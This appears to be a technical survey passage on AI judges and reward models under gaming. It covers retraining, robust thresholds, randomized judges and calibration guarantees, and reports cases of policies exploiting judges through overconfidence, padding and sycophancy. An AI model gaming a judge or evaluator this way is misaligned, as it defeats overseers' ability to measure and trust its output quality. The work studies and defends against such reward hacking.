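The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a fixed reward model with eight billion parameters. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens of an answer. They ran each version four times, for 600 steps per run, with a KL penalty weight λ of 0.02. The tests included TriviaQA, which asks factual questions with open-ended answers, and the multiple-choice test MMLU.

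| Measure | Before training | No length penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The larger length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but it made the policy less accurate and more confident. The policy's confidence also became less informative, as the chance that it was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the length penalty caused none of these problems.

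Lamparth and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to reward models, which tend to prefer confident answers, and to a length penalty, which discourages hedging because it takes extra words. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the damage. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, so most of the overconfidence comes from additional mistakes. They did not test directly whether the judge's preference for confidence drove the change. They used one judge, one policy and one set of training prompts, and the 95% interval for the lowest accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

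A simplified model from their theory shows how substitution can happen. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and true quality, and that these features follow a bell curve in the reference model's answers. If the developer removes length from the score, the average confidence of the best response π* changes by

−(covariance of length and confidence) / λ.

If confident answers tend to be shorter, the covariance between confidence and length is negative, so removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident. With a covariance of −0.5 and λ = 1, average confidence rises by 0.5. By the same rule, quality falls if longer answers tend to be better and rises if they tend to be worse.

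The outcome therefore depends on the reference model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that with the same judge, correction and test set, the result can be a clean success, a success that strengthens another bias, a harmful substitution or a plain loss of quality. A score computed only from the test set can't distinguish these cases, even if it uses the true quality of every test answer. If the test answers come from the reference model, the developer can partly overcome this by reweighting them to imitate the trained policy, but this is unreliable if the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

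To distinguish the cases, one can compare policies trained with and without the correction, measuring the quality of their answers and the other biases in them. This comparison works almost by definition, but it covers only the biases that someone thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none contained enough information to confirm a clean success.

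They also retested two published corrections for length on five reward models, using each model to choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. One correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to different prompts. But choosing the best of 64 means comparing answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The chosen answers got worse for two reward models and better for two. The other correction brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four of them. Correcting a single bias can therefore work, but a developer has to test the correction on the same kind of comparison that the optimization uses.

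Length may also be related to sycophancy. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although the training experiment found no significant change in it.

### An accurate judge of poor answers

The following example shows how much quality a developer can lose by minimizing performative risk, which counts only the judge's errors. Suppose a policy can give a detailed answer or a stock reply that refers the user elsewhere, and the reference model gives each half the time. Detailed answers have a quality of 1 or 0.6 with equal probability, and no judge can tell the better ones from the worse. Stock replies always have a quality of 0.2. The loss is squared error, λ is 0.05 and the policy reaches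 π*.

| Judge | Score for detailed answers | Score for stock replies | Share of detailed answers | Performative risk | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.8 | 0.2 | over 99.9% | 0.040 | 0.80 |
| Skewed | 0 | 0.2 | 1.8% | 0.012 | 0.21 |

The skewed judge has less than a third of the fair judge's performative risk because the policy trained with it writes almost nothing but stock replies, which are easy to grade. A developer who minimized performative risk would choose the skewed judge and get much worse answers.

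Retraining does better here. The policy still writes a few detailed answers, which show the skewed judge's mistake, and with enough labels a single refit raises their score to 0.8. Of the two judges, only the fair one is stable. Without a KL penalty, however, the policy would stop writing detailed answers, and the skewed judge would be stable too.

*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) gives the example of a teacher who may care more about getting students to learn than about ranking them accurately. The paper treats people's outcomes and the accuracy of predictions as separate objectives that generally call for different rules. But in its linear model, one rule is best for both when the decision-maker can see every relevant feature. Attias and colleagues also show that the two aims can be compatible, in a model where each person has a fixed set of possible improvements.

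A defender of performative prediction can reply that the developer may choose the loss, such as the judge's squared error plus w times the shortfall in quality (1 − quality). In the example, any w above about 0.05 makes the fair judge the better choice. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* gives an algorithm for such a weighted combination in its own setting.

With this reply, performative risk remains a reasonable aim, but the quality term doesn't help a developer who only retrains the judge. The answers are already fixed during a refit, so the term is the same for every candidate judge, and retraining leads to the same judges whatever the value of w. The term matters only to a method that accounts for how the policy will respond to the judge, as the algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues does.

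## How much accuracy does a robust judge give up?

A developer can make a judge harder to game by raising its threshold for acceptance or by having it ignore features that are easy to fake. Either change can make the judge less accurate on answers that nobody has tailored to it. Either can also make it reject good answers unless they are altered to score higher. If the developer has misjudged how much gaming to expect, the judge may do badly even on gamed answers.

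In the threshold example, a bar of 0.7 made no errors because it allowed for a reach of 0.2, the amount by which gaming could raise an answer's apparent quality. The table compares this bar with lower ones and shows what happens when the reach is not 0.2.

| Threshold | Errors if nobody games | Errors if the reach is 0.2, as assumed | Errors if gaming costs half as much | Average cost to good answers |
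|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0.4 |

If gaming is free, every answer passes under all three thresholds, and the judge misclassifies half of them.

The error rate here is the difference between the reach a threshold allows for and the true reach, so overestimating the cost of gaming causes more errors than underestimating it by the same factor. If the true cost is half what the developer assumed, the reach doubles to 0.4 and a threshold of 0.7 errs on 20% of answers. If the true cost is twice what the developer assumed, the reach falls to 0.1 and the same threshold errs on 10%.

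The last column uses the assumed cost of gaming, on a scale where acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. With a threshold of 0.7, the 40% of good answers that start below it have an average cost of 1 and the rest have none, so the average over all good answers is 0.4.

A cutoff of 0.7 makes fewer errors than a cutoff of 0.5 once more than half of the answers are gamed. The share of gamed answers may pass half when a judge is used in training, as the policy learns what the judge rewards, but it may never get that high for a judge that mostly compares other developers' finished models.

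### The burden on good answers

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the cost in the last column the social burden. It is the lowest cost of getting accepted, averaged over everyone who deserves acceptance. They prove that any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the ordinary rule also imposes a greater burden.

The proof assumes that raising one's apparent chance of a good outcome takes effort, that larger increases take more effort, and that lowering it takes none. Nobody then raises their chance beyond the lowest one that the rule accepts, so every rule works like a threshold on that chance. Raising the threshold improves accuracy up to a point, because it shuts out more bad cases than good ones. But it never makes acceptance easier for anyone, so the burden can grow but not shrink.

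The first view recommends the Stackelberg solution, which has the highest accuracy after gaming but also, among the thresholds worth considering, the highest burden. Milli and colleagues suggest that many institutions should choose a lower threshold. In the threshold example, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 removes half of the errors and imposes a quarter of the burden that 0.7 does. Retraining from 0.5 also stopped at 0.6, so a developer who retrains gets a judge that is less accurate than the one the first view recommends but imposes a lighter burden.

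Extra effort doesn't burden a policy, but a strict judge can still burden users, who have to read the additional citations and longer explanations that a good answer needs to pass. Some of the change that the KL penalty allows also goes to decoration instead of quality. These points are inferences from the theory, which is about people.

The burden can also be unequal. Careless applicants make grammatical errors in job applications, but so do careful applicants writing in a second language, and a stricter rule is harder for the second group to meet. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Assuming a simple cost for each point of credit score, raising the threshold therefore widened the gap in burden between the two groups. An AI judge could similarly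 disadvantage correct answers written in an unusual style.

A developer who doesn't know how quickly gaming will develop can start with the ordinary threshold and raise it over time. Milli and colleagues give the example of romance authors who gradually learned from one another in private chat groups how to game Amazon's book recommendations. A policy also needs time to find a judge's weaknesses, so a threshold that rises during training would avoid rejecting good answers early, when few answers are gamed.

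### Why robustness and accuracy can conflict

This conflict is sharper in image classification. Small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training counters this by training the classifier on images altered with the worst of these changes. The resulting classifiers are harder to fool but usually less accurate on unaltered images.

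*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case where robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. In a version for a judge, half of all answers are good, and one feature that is hard to fake, such as whether the cited sources exist, correctly indicates whether an answer is good 95% of the time. The judge also sees 900 small cues of style, each averaging +0.1 in good answers and −0.1 in bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A single cue is right only 54% of the time, but averaging all 900 reduces the standard deviation to 1/30, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.

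An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.2 can reverse the cues, so that good answers average −0.1 on them and bad answers average +0.1. A judge that relies on the cues is then right 0.1% of the time. The feature that is hard to fake is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 doesn't change its sign, and a judge that uses it alone is still right 95% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no judge can have both advantages. If a judge errs on a share δ of ordinary answers, its accuracy against this adversary is at most

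δ × 0.95/0.05 = 19δ.

A judge with 99% ordinary accuracy can't exceed 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can't exceed 76%. More data wouldn't raise these limits, because they come from the features.

This adversary tries to cause mistakes of both kinds, so it also makes good answers look bad. A policy is rewarded only for acceptance, which changes the result. Suppose the policy can raise any answer's cues by up to a fixed amount and does so whenever that gets the answer accepted.

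| Judge | Accuracy if nobody games | Accuracy if answers can gain 0.2 | Accuracy if answers can gain 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts if the average cue is above 0 | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Accepts if the average cue is above 0.2 | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Uses only the feature that is hard to fake | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A judge scoring a policy can therefore keep its accuracy by raising its threshold, as the first view recommends, but only if the developer has estimated the policy's reach correctly. Relying on the feature that is hard to fake lowers accuracy by five percentage points but doesn't require that estimate.

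### Is the conflict inherent?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images don't resemble the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the distance between the closest two training images from different classes is about seven times the size of the changes researchers usually allow. If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate, and no change smaller than r can alter the class it assigns. The construction has no such gap, because the cues of good and bad cases overlap.

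Yang and colleagues therefore blame training methods. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network generalized poorly. It classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones, compared with 93.8% of new ones for an ordinary network. Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training, recovered some of the loss. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one robust method's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. An ordinary network with dropout was still more accurate on unaltered images, at 96.7%.

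Another explanation is a shortage of data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that even correctly labelled extra examples can make a model worse. Suppose quality depends on an answer's correctness, with a weight of 1, and not at all on its length. A judge trained on too little data gives both features a weight of 0. The developer then adds one example that is one unit higher on both features and is correctly scored 1. Many pairs of weights fit this example, and if training favours small weights, each feature gets 0.5. The error in the weight on correctness has halved, but the judge now rewards length. If the variance of length across answers is more than three times that of correctness, the judge's average error goes up.

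Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, and they suggested that the loss could vanish with unlimited data. In earlier experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, however, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, and reduced it when data were plentiful.

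A model would also face a trade-off if it were too simple to represent a rule that is both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains the results for large networks, which can fit even random labels. The explanation is more plausible for small judges. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, found that widening a small judge largely eliminated its collapse.

Raghunathan and colleagues propose robust self-training as a remedy. An ordinary model labels many unlabelled examples, and the robust model learns to match those labels while also resisting altered inputs. They prove that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it achieved higher ordinary and robust accuracy than plain adversarial training at every training set size. The method might suit judges, since human verdicts are expensive but a policy can produce any number of unlabelled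 answers.

The trade-off persists in practice, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls it hard to handle. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss of ordinary accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four tests, and only two robust classifiers did better than their ordinary counterparts. In about half of the comparisons the designs matched exactly, and the range for these was similar, from 4 to 14 points. The loss was smallest in a test that allowed only weak attacks. This is consistent with a proof recounted in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) that, as the permitted changes shrink to nothing, adversarial training merely selects the classifier with the shortest boundary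 from among the most accurate ones.

The argument from separation is weaker for AI judges than for images, because a good answer and a bad one can differ by a single word, such as "not". But the relevant distance is the cost of moving from one to the other. In Hardt and colleagues' game, if making a bad answer pass as a good one always costs at least 2, a judge that accepts exactly the good answers makes no errors, with or without gaming, and imposes no burden. Whether a judge has to give up accuracy therefore depends largely on whether it has access to features that are hard to fake.

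We also can't tell from the image results how a policy trained against a robust judge would turn out. That requires training one policy against the ordinary judge and another against the robust one, then comparing them by an outside standard. The judge's own test results aren't enough, as Lamparth and colleagues found when a length penalty that worked as intended also made the policy less accurate.

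### Hybrid judges

The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues can lose accuracy because, with a linear cost, it sets each feature's weight by the assumed cost of changing that feature and uses the data only to set the threshold. A feature that predicts spam well but is easy to change gets little weight, even if few spammers change it.

To recover some of this information, Hardt and colleagues blend the two sets of weights:

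(1 − γ) × cost weights + γ × ordinary classifier's weights.

Setting γ = 0 gives the original algorithm, and γ = 1 gives the ordinary classifier with its threshold moved to allow for gaming. On the Brazilian reviews, blends were more accurate than the original algorithm over a fairly wide range of conditions, even though the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. Blending makes most sense when gaming is moderate and the ordinary classifier's score is fairly hard to raise.

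Image classifiers provide some independent support. Among the 98 robust models in Bunzel's largest test, the most accurate was 4.3 points behind the best ordinary model, even though it combined a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

### Choosing among judges at random

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) let the decision-maker publish several classifiers and draw one at random for each decision. The best way of randomising is never worse than the best single classifier, because always drawing the same classifier is a special case of randomising.

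Choosing between classifiers at random can deter gaming altogether. Suppose acceptance is worth 2 to a bad applicant, who could satisfy either of two classifiers at a cost of 1.5, but both only at a cost above 2. The applicant would game a single classifier. But if each classifier is used half the time, satisfying one is worth only 1 on average, so the applicant doesn't try. If satisfying one classifier cost less than 1, the applicant would still game it but get in only half the time.

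This works only if the classifiers are vulnerable to different tricks. The threshold example has only one trick, and a mixture of thresholds 0.5 and 0.7 misclassifies 10% of answers with or without gaming, the same as a single threshold of 0.6.

Geary and Gouk tested pairs of decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, on data about credit card fraud, loans and houses. At the level of gaming difficulty that most favoured pairs, the best pair they found was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate after simulated gaming than the best single tree. Pairs had no advantage when gaming was so hard that nobody did it or so easy that everyone could satisfy both trees. Using more than two trees added little.

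They also compared the published mixture with a single hidden tree. On the fraud data, the hidden tree did at least as well at first, but it fell behind once people had pooled 100 of its decisions. People can use past decisions to work out which tree is hidden, but they can't predict which tree will be drawn from the mixture.

In training, a developer could get the same deterrent without randomness by averaging the judges' scores, since this affects a policy in the same way as drawing a new judge for each answer. *Rubric Dropout* uses a related technique, randomly omitting criteria.

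### Randomized evaluation

An evaluator can also randomize the tasks instead of the judge. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies companies that train models to do well on public benchmarks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, a company has no reason to improve on anything else. If the evaluator draws a task at random from a private collection, the company does best by improving on every task it thinks might come up, including some the evaluator doesn't know about.

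How well this works depends on the company's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most 4B times the distance between two distributions: the company's beliefs about what the evaluator will test and the true importance of each task. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. The loss can never exceed B, so the guarantee is informative only when the distance, which runs from 0 to 1, is below a quarter.

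Repeated evaluation reveals the collection. Even for a company that knows every task and starts with the right beliefs, the guaranteed limit on the loss grows to

4B × m / (m + number of possible tasks)

after the company has seen m sampled tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and ten per round, the limit is 0.36B after ten rounds and stops being informative after about 33. Using fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes scores noisier, since quadrupling the number of tasks only halves the typical error. To keep the incentive alive, the evaluator has to keep finding tasks that correct the gaps in its collection.

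Randomized evaluation works on a company that can form expectations about hidden tasks. A policy in training responds to the scores it receives, so a criterion that never affects those scores can't directly influence the policy. Randomized evaluation therefore suits a judge that tests finished models better than one that trains them.

### Allowing for uncertain costs

A developer who knows only a range for the difficulty of gaming can choose the judge with the smallest worst-case error. If the reach in the threshold example is between 0 and 0.2, that judge has a threshold of 0.6 and errs on at most 10% of answers. If the range extends to 0.4, the best threshold is 0.7 and the worst-case error is 20%. This approach helps when the range is narrow, but not when gaming might take no effort, because every threshold then has the same worst-case error.

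The rule a judge uses now can also change how costly it is to game the judge later. When American colleges stopped requiring standardized tests, demand for test preparation fell and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models such effects in two stages. The decision-maker knows the costs in the first stage but only a range for those in the second, and that range depends on the first-stage rule. The method looks for the rule with the best combined result over both stages, assuming the worst costs in that range.

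In simulations based partly on college admissions data, this approach gave up some accuracy in the first stage but had a lower total loss than a method that ignored how the current rule affects the difficulty of later gaming. Part of the gain came from choosing a first rule that made later gaming harder. An earlier judge could also affect later gaming when a developer retrains the judge but continues training the same policy. A policy that has learned to add impressive citations under one judge can keep adding them under the next with little extra KL penalty, if the developer measures the penalty from the latest policy.

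## Can a promised rate of human agreement survive training against the judge?

A judge can have a low average loss and still fall short of a promised rate of human agreement on the cases it decides itself. Suppose it decides a fifth of all cases, sends the rest to people, and gets half of its own decisions wrong. It errs on only 10% of cases overall, but humans agree with half of its decisions. The theorems on retraining concern average loss, so they don't settle whether a human-agreement guarantee still holds once a policy has trained against the judge.

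### What calibration at a stable judge implies

Perdomo and colleagues describe performatively stable models as calibrated against the outcomes they bring about instead of past outcomes. A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often humans agree with it. For example, humans would agree with 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence. A calibrated judge that decided only cases where it was at least 90% confident would meet a 90% target for human agreement. If it were also stable, it would still meet that target after another round of training.

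However, a stable judge is only the best available judge on its own data. Retraining may therefore not correct an overconfident one if no available judge gives the same verdicts with lower confidence. In the threshold example, the stable judge with a threshold of 0.6 accepts every answer with a true quality of 0.4 or more, so humans agree with only 83% of its acceptances.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the judge decides any cases. A judge that is 50% confident about everything can be perfectly calibrated and never reach a 90% threshold.

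### Recalibrating after each round of training

A developer can instead reset the judge on each new policy's outputs. Consider an invented judge that decides a case only by accepting the answer and sends every other answer to a person. Its one setting is its strictness, between 0 and 1. When a judge of strictness s′ grades a policy trained against strictness s, it disagrees with humans on

0.20(1 − s′) + 0.08s

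of the answers it accepts. A stricter judge makes fewer mistakes on the same outputs, but training against a stricter judge makes the policy better at getting past it. For untrained outputs, s is 0.

The target is 10% disagreement. Setting the expression equal to 0.10 gives the rule for recalibration, s′ = 0.5 + 0.4s.

| Recalibration | New strictness | Disagreement on current outputs | Disagreement after training against the new judge |
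|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 10% | 14% |
| Second | 0.7 | 10% | 11.6% |
| Third | 0.78 | 10% | 10.6% |
| Limit | 0.833 | 10% | 10% |

Each round of training breaks the promised rate of agreement, which holds only in the limit. But each recalibration is correct for the outputs the developer has just labelled, so the promise holds if the developer then stops training and uses the recalibrated judge only to grade the finished policy. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robots, similarly says that a statistical guarantee for a failure detector holds for a frozen policy but weakens for one trained against the detector.

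The later failures are also hard to notice. With 500 fresh labels on accepted answers, the typical sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a disagreement rate of 14% would be detectable but one of 10.6% would not.

If 0.25 replaces 0.08 in the formula, disagreement after training is 0.20 + 0.05s. That is at least 20%, and it rises as the judge gets stricter. The developer can then keep the promise during training only by sending every case to people.

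### Starting strict and loosening gradually

With the original figure of 0.08, a developer could start at a strictness of 1, where disagreement after training is 8%. The same recalibration rule then lowers the strictness to 0.9, 0.86 and 0.844, and disagreement after training rises to 9.2%, 9.7% and 9.9%. The strictness approaches the same limit as before, and human agreement never falls below the promised rate.

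This works because loosening the judge reduces gaming in the example. If loosening might increase gaming, the developer needs a safety margin. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, provide one. Their procedure starts from a threshold so strict that it causes no errors. In each round, the developer deploys the current threshold and labels a fresh sample of the resulting cases. For each looser threshold, the developer then calculates

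observed error + sampling margin + τ × reduction in the threshold.

The last term accounts for the change in the data that the looser threshold will cause. The developer moves to the loosest threshold that keeps the total within the limit, and repeats this until the steps become small.

For example, suppose the limit is 10%, the current threshold is 0.9, τ is 0.5 and the sampling margin is 2%. Suppose also that the error on the latest sample would be 5% at a threshold of 0.86 and 6% at 0.80. The totals are then 9% and 13%, so the developer can move to 0.86 but not to 0.80.

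Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the error rate stays within the limit in every round and ends close to it. The proof requires τ to be at least the sensitivity ε, the most the distribution of losses can move per unit change in the threshold. Developers rarely know ε, so they have to estimate an upper bound from what they know about the problem. If τ is too small, the guarantee can fail, and if it is too large, the procedure takes more rounds or never leaves the strictest threshold.

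One test of the procedure used credit records, with simulated applicants who could lower their apparent risk by 0.3. The system approved low-risk applicants automatically and sent the rest to human review. With 2,000 labelled cases per round, wrong approvals stayed within the 30% limit as reliably as promised when τ was at least ε, which was estimated to be no more than 1.38. Some smaller values of τ also worked. A version that controls the average of the worst 10% of losses needed 10,000 cases per round.

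The 30% limit is a share of all applicants, not of those approved. The proof requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss on any case. This holds when errors are counted as a share of all cases, but it can fail when they are counted as a share of decided cases, because a stricter judge may stop deciding some cases it had decided correctly. If a judge decides half of all cases, a developer would need an overall limit of 5% to promise at most 10% disagreement on decided cases. The developer can measure the share of cases the judge decides without human labels, but training can change that share.

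### A guarantee at the stable point

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* seeks a guarantee that holds once retraining has settled. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels for each case and guarantees how often the set includes the true one. If a judge has two possible verdicts, a set containing both amounts to abstaining. Such a set is never wrong, so all the errors are in cases the judge decides, but the promised rate again refers to all cases, including those where it abstains.

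The method retrains the model until it is close to the stable one, then calibrates the sets on fresh data from the final model. If the final model is a distance d from the stable one, the promised rate falls by at most εd, where ε is the sensitivity measured in total variation distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

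If ε is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the promised rate in every environment with that sensitivity unless it always abstains. The proof compares two nearly indistinguishable environments. In a version with a judge, the true approval rate is always 0.1 percentage points above the judge's forecast in one environment and 0.1 points below it in the other, except at the ends of the range. At any forecast, the two rates differ by at most 0.2 points, which a few hundred labels would not reveal. Yet the stable forecast is 99.9% approval in the first environment and 0.1% in the second, so the correct verdicts are opposite. More labels could reveal this difference, but the developer would always miss some smaller one. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular judge with ε above 1 may still achieve the promised rate.

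When ε is below 1, feedback can multiply a small error by 1/(1 − ε). Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − ε)² times as many labels to offset this. That is four times as many if ε is 0.5 and 100 times as many if ε is 0.9. Simulations fitted this pattern fairly closely. In a credit test with simulated gaming, the coverage of intervals calibrated on untouched data fell well below the 90% target as gaming increased. The new method kept coverage close to 90% by widening its intervals.

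Under a simpler bound, which *C-GRPO* (2026) applies to a model in training, the promised rate can fall by at most the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data. The bound is of little use after heavy training, when this distance may be close to 1.

### Why an acceptance threshold can make outputs jump

These guarantees need a finite ε, which may not exist if the judge uses an acceptance threshold. Suppose a stock answer makes up 20% of the reference model's answers and gets the judge's highest score, 0.80. The policy earns a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.801, the judge accepts nothing, and the best response π* is the reference model itself. With a threshold of 0.799, the judge accepts the stock answer, and π* gives it 65% of the time. Any change in the threshold that crosses 0.80, however small, would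 shift the outputs by the same amount.

A threshold doesn't always have this effect. In an example from *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, a lender moves its credit cutoff slightly, and only applicants between the old and new cutoffs get a different decision. If receiving a loan changes the chance of repayment by a fixed amount, ε is that amount times the density of applicants near the cutoff, so the data change smoothly as long as applicants' scores are spread out.

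Gaming can undo this, because people who do just enough to pass gather at the threshold. In Li and colleagues' simulation, applicants lowered their apparent risk by the full 0.3 rather than by just enough to pass, so they did not gather there, which made the test easier. For an AI judge, using the numerical score as the reward would remove the jump at the threshold, but a small λ could still make ε large.

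### Calibrating for a list of possible alterations

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) replaces the limit on sensitivity with a list of ways people might alter their cases. For each labelled case, the method finds the alteration on the list that makes the true label look least plausible. It then calibrates on these worst versions. If future cases resemble the calibration cases before anyone alters them, the worst versions of both also resemble each other. The resulting sets therefore include the true label at the promised rate, whichever alteration on the list people choose.

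Like most work on strategic classification, the method assumes that alterations never change the true label, so a developer can reuse one set of labels. For an AI judge, the list of alterations might include adding confident wording or irrelevant citations to labelled answers.

On three data sets with simulated gaming and a 90% target, the prediction sets included the true label 87–92% of the time, compared with 15–76% for ordinary conformal prediction. The prediction sets also grew, by about one label on average in one test of a spam filter. With only two labels, most of the new sets probably contained both and so were no help in choosing between them. Starting from a repeatedly retrained model reduced the increase to 0.38 labels.

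If people use an alteration that is not on the list, the promised rate falls by at most the average total variation distance between the true alteration and the closest one listed. For alterations without randomness, even a tiny mismatch can raise this distance to 1, which makes the bound useless. Training is a particularly hard test for such a list because a policy can find tricks nobody thought to include.

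### Reusing old labels

A developer can calculate how likely a policy is to give any particular answer before and after training, whereas a bank can't know exactly how a new rule will change its applicants. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use these probabilities to make old labels reusable. If human verdicts on an answer don't depend on which policy wrote it, the developer can weight each labelled answer by its probability after training divided by its probability before.

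For example, suppose a judge decides every case, wrongly accepts every padded answer and errs on 5% of the others. Padded answers make up 1% of the reference model's output, so disagreement is about 6%. If training raises their share to 30%, reweighting the old labels gives a disagreement rate of 33.5%. The developer could cap each answer's probability at three times its original value and rescale the results to add up to 1. Padded answers would then fall to about 4% of the output and disagreement to about 9%.

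Prinster and colleagues' method starts with a very low cap, which reproduces the original policy, and raises it as long as the estimated error stays within the limit. The estimate includes an allowance for a worst-case answer that the calibration data may have missed. With 500 labels, this allowance is roughly 0.6 percentage points for a cap of 3 but 9 points for a cap of 50, most of a 10% limit.

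The average error is then at most the limit plus a term that depends on how much the cap would change if one labelled case were different. The proof assumes that the starting policy already meets the limit, that the mix of prompts stays the same and that the weights are exact, although in practice the weights are approximate. The guarantee applies to the capped policy, not to whatever policy training produces.

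In a test on designing sequences that resemble biological molecules, more than 80% of an uncontrolled model's proposals became invalid, while the method controlled this share. A related method in the same paper controlled the share of false statements among the medical claims that a filter kept. That share is a closer match to disagreement on decided cases than an error rate over all cases, but the data in this test did not change in response to the filter.

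Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, point out that a promise about the average can fail for a particular calibration set. Their version bounds the probability of failure in each deployment, but they prove this only in the limit of many rounds. They also warn that estimates from ordinary reweighting can vary widely when policies diverge. This problem is severe for language models because, at a KL divergence of 10, a typical answer is about 22,000 times as likely as before training.

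### Calibration when outcomes can respond in any way

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasts can be calibrated however strongly or abruptly outcomes respond to them. The proof uses multicalibration, which requires forecasts to match outcomes on average within many overlapping groups, not only overall. Some online algorithms achieve this for any sequence of outcomes. Picking one of the algorithm's past prediction rules at random for each case, as with stable mixtures, then makes the forecasts multicalibrated for the outcomes they bring about.

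For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, such a forecaster is also stable if the calibration tests include the predictions of every rule it is compared with. One of the groups could be the cases a judge accepts, so that the judge's average confidence on those cases would match the rate of human agreement. But the algorithm Perdomo uses requires tests that vary continuously with the forecast, so a hard acceptance threshold would have to be replaced with a steep, continuous ramp.

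The result allows forecasts to change outcomes but not the features that the forecaster sees. For example, a health forecast can affect whether a patient later falls ill, but not the patient's past. Policy training violates this restriction because the judge's scores change the answers, which are the judge's inputs. The result would apply more naturally to human reviewers whose verdicts depend on the score the judge shows them.

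Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be useless. Suppose the true chance of approval is one percentage point above any forecast of up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who randomly announces either 50% or very slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, yet has nearly the highest possible squared error. With a 90% target, a judge that forecast this way would send every case to people, although one that always forecast approval would be right 99% of the time. Calibrated probabilities need not rule out either verdict, so the result is compatible with the impossibility theorem.

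Stable mixtures also need no limit on the response, and they allow features to change too. But *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves a theorem about their average loss, not about agreement on the cases a judge decides.

### Fresh labels or a known response

| Method | Fresh human labels every round? | What the developer must know or assume about the response |
|---|---|---|
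| Recalibration on each new policy | Yes | Nothing if training then stops; otherwise, that the process settles |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | An upper bound on ε |
| *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* | Yes, until retraining settles | ε is below 1 |
| Csillag and colleagues | No | A list of alterations, none of which changes the true label |
| Prinster and colleagues | No, if the policy stays close to earlier ones | The policy's probabilities, and that verdicts don't depend on the policy |
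| Perdomo | Yes, while learning | No bound, but only outcomes may respond |

A judge's acceptance rate can't replace human labels. In a simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the same rise in acceptance could occur under three different assignments of correct answers. The share of correct answers increased under two and eventually fell under the third.

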